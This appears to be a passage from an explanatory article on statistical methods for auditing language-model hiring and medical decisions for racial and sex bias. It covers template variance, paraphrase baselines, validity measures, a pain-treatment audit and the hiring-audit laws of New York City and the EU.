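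Leave formats and contexts aside for a moment. With *k* templates and *n* different pairs of résumés for each, the standard error of the average gap is

√(σ_T² / k + σ_e² / kn)

where σ_T is the standard deviation of the gap between templates and σ_e is the standard deviation between single pairs. Suppose σ_T is 2 percentage points. In the invented audit where 40 of 1,000 pairs got different answers, σ_e is about 20 points.

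| Templates | Pairs per template | Total pairs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 pp |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.9 pp |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.1 pp |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.8 pp |

With five templates, the standard error can't fall below about 0.9 points (2/√5), however many résumés the auditor adds. Because the auditor must also estimate the spread between templates from only five gaps, the 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors (2.5 points) either side of the estimate, instead of the usual 2 standard errors. A thousand pairs spread over 20 templates give a more precise answer than 50,000 pairs spread over five. With a single template, the auditor can't estimate the spread, and the usual interval doesn't account for it.

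The 2 points are an assumption. Neutral paraphrases probably vary less, and prompts that differ in tone or company detail may vary more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same reasoning to model evaluations in general and recommends a small pilot to find where the variation lies. In simulations, intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and judge missed the true value more often as the number of test items grew. But in Messing's safety data, wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, compared with 44% for the choice of judge model. Those figures describe scores, not gaps between groups, so a hiring audit needs its own pilot.

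The auditor should also state whether the interval applies only to the tested prompts or to the wider set of prompts they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Likewise, five templates can give a narrow interval for those five prompts and a wide one for prompts like them.

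### Choosing what to vary

The templates should come from the intended use, because five paraphrases by one auditor support a conclusion only about that auditor's paraphrases. For the shop, the templates could be its current prompt, earlier versions, and prompts that several managers wrote independently for the same job, all with the company details that the real software includes.

The auditor should report a separate gap for each answer format, because an average over yes-or-no decisions and rankings doesn't describe any real application. Messing treats prompts as interchangeable only if they share the same task, answer format and reasoning setting. Each kind of identity signal should also have its own gap. Using every template with every format and signal ensures that a difference between, say, names and dialect doesn't come from differences in the templates.

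Prompts made by recombining the same parts provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, made 36 prompt wrappers by crossing two sets of six. Treating them as 36 independent prompts gave a reliability estimate of 0.63 for the measurement, while the correct analysis gave 0.26. Audit templates made by crossing six openings with six closings would have the same problem.

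### Fixing the analysis in advance

Testing combinations of formats, signals and templates produces many gaps, and an auditor could report whichever one looks best. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues on research data labelled by language models, in which choosing the model and prompt dishonestly could reverse the direction of 68% of the significant effects. The auditor should therefore choose one main comparison, and the rule for judging it, before collecting data.

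An auditor who wants to show that the gap is negligible also needs enough templates. Equivalence tests use a 90% interval, which in the five-template example extends 1.9 points either side of the estimate. That audit could not rule out a gap of 1 point even if its estimate were exactly zero. Ruling out a gap that size would take at least 13 templates, and more if the estimate were not zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran combined equivalence tests with planted disparities. They caught their composition error by checking that both groups had the same applications. They also recalculated their results leaving out each of the 40 names in turn, and the main results barely changed.

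### Comparing a name with an irrelevant change

When a new name changes a model's answer, any other small edit might have changed it too. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the answers changed. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. They recommend matching the length of the two edits, because longer paraphrases change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrase grew from 5% to 60% of the text.

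Rerunning the same prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. In another test by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than reruns of the same prompt did, but 12 of those 14 did not show significantly more change than a paraphrase did. They also ran the 70 decision scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues on two Llama models. Some demographic differences were as large as 1.0 in log odds, but none was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. This doesn't overturn the original result, which came from Claude 2.0.

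However, the share of changed answers is a poor measure of bias because it ignores direction. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show how little a real gap adds to it. If the chance of a "yes" is *p* under one name and *q* under the other, the expected share of changed answers is

½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part before the plus sign is how often answers change when the auditor repeats each prompt. If a model says "yes" to 60% of White names and 50% of Black names on the same borderline application, that part is 49%. The gap of 10 percentage points raises the total only to 50%, so the disparity would be almost invisible.

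The better comparison uses signed gaps, which show the direction of the difference between groups. An auditor can swap one set of White names for another, or one hobby for another, and calculate the gap as if the two sets were different groups. If these irrelevant swaps often produce gaps of 2 points, a 2-point gap between Black and White names is weak evidence of racial bias. Signed gaps can also reveal a bias that the share of changed answers hides. When Yang and colleagues changed professional biographies from male to female, Qwen3 32B's log odds of choosing "professor" over "nurse" fell by about 0.5, although the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than with a paraphrase.

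Irrelevant changes to a résumé can have large effects. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote profiles of 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. They presented each profile as bullet points, in wordier language, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the kind of layout damage that file conversion causes. An automatic check removed 5 of the 510 versions for failing to preserve the facts. Six open models then scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same occupation.

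Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate model, scoring the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs. But changing how both résumés were presented altered the result in 29.6% of its comparisons, and in 28.5% to 45.6% of the other models' comparisons. Some of these changes matter little, since a fifth of the original pairs were equally qualified and a move from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change. Chen and Xiao don't report scoring identical résumés more than once, so part of the instability could be noise.

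The study did not include name swaps, so it provides a baseline but no estimate of bias. An auditor could extend it by testing every version with several names. If changing the name altered 5% of Llama's comparisons, it would affect individual results less than the layout does, but it could still do more harm to a group if most of the changes went against its members.

### Checking that the screening works

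A model that gives every applicant the same score has no gap and is useless for hiring. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore measured two things. Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better-qualified candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equally qualified pairs in which it declines to choose. They generated résumés from real job advertisements and added or removed one to three qualifications, much as Roy and colleagues did. These are some of the results for software engineers:

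| Model and prompt | Criterion validity | Discriminant validity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, original | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B, original | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B, reworded by a person | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Llama looks as even-handed as Claude, but it also declined to choose in 26% of the pairs where one candidate was clearly better, which an audit with only equally matched candidates would not have shown.

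The paper describes its results as similar across prompts. That is fair on average, since the human rewording lowered criterion validity by 0.06, but not for Gemma. Nearly all of Gemma's errors under the new wording were refusals to choose, so the wording seems to have made it more likely to declare a tie but no more likely to prefer weaker candidates. When the models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they generally picked White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The validity scores are probably too high, because criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average with real résumés.

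### A recent audit of pain treatment

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026) used many of these safeguards. Its pilot study also shows how a poor test case can hide bias. The cases stated the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time, whatever the patient's race or sex, so the researchers removed the rating.

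In the main study, 17 models in 24 configurations assessed patients of four races and two sexes. The most informative part used 50 cases written by a clinician. The researchers compared each identity with a White man in the same case and averaged the repeats within each case so that they didn't count as extra cases. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. In the clinician's cases, the equivalence tests ruled out differences of more than half a point on the 10-point pain scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker. For 9 of 238 comparisons, the tests could not rule out a 10-percentage-point difference in how often the model offered an opioid.

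Using several names per group revealed that nearly all of an apparent group difference came from one name. With the researchers' own six cases, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's. But other patients scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker and only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. The researchers didn't test this contrast formally, but an audit with Greg Baker as its only White man could have reported a bias against White men.

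The audit's main weakness is that it used one prompt wording for each set of cases, so its intervals include no variation between templates. It was also not preregistered. While the researchers were testing their analysis, adding another model changed the random numbers in the test, which moved one corrected p-value from 0.064 to 0.044 even though its data had not changed. They fixed the method, but the shift shows why an auditor should settle the analysis code early.

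The results also depended on how the researchers ran a model. Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than on a local computer, where it ran in a compressed form. An employer or hospital should therefore audit the exact setup it will use.

### Testing whether a short audit predicts a realistic one

To justify using a short audit in place of a realistic one, a researcher has to show that it can forecast the realistic gap for a new model. The researcher runs both audits on the same models, sets one model aside, and fits a line to the rest:

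realistic gap = a + b × short gap

The researcher then uses the line to predict the realistic gap for the model left out. After repeating this for every model, the researcher compares the average error with the error from ignoring the short audit and guessing the average realistic gap of the other models. Leaving out a whole family of models at a time is a harder test, because related models often behave alike.

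The racial gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured in seven models allow a small test of whether a model's gap with the simple prompt predicts its gap with the Meta text. Forecasting the second gap from the first with a line misses by 4.7 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other six models misses by only 3.2. For Gemma 3 12B, the line forecasts a lead of 1.1 points for White candidates, but Black candidates led by 10.3. Using the simple-prompt gaps makes the forecasts worse here, but seven models are very few, and five of those gaps lay between 0.5 and 1.1 points, which leaves little variation to forecast from.

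*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examined whether models keep their relative standing on safety tests when researchers change the benchmark or the software around the model. It estimated stability at 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no stable differences between models) to 1 (perfectly stable differences). Because the study included only five models, this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

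### What the law requires

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit is based on the impact ratio, which Bommasani and colleagues also used. This is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of the group scoring above the median. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, employers do not have to act on the results.

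A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general.

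The impact ratio would not reveal prompt sensitivity, and pooling a year's records can hide it. Suppose an employer uses one prompt for half the year and another for the rest, with the same number of applicants in each half. Both prompts select 40% of White applicants, but the first selects 30% of Black applicants and the second 42%. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 under the first prompt, below the usual warning level of 0.8, but 36/40, or 0.90, over the whole year. The median rule can also miss a gap among the highest scores, which determine who is chosen when an employer interviews only a few people.

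The EU AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, examine their data for bias, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and robust. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest, so employers should confirm which date applies. The duties to manage risks and ensure robustness could cover a gap that appears when someone rewords a prompt, but the Act does not require an identity swap or set a number of prompts to test.
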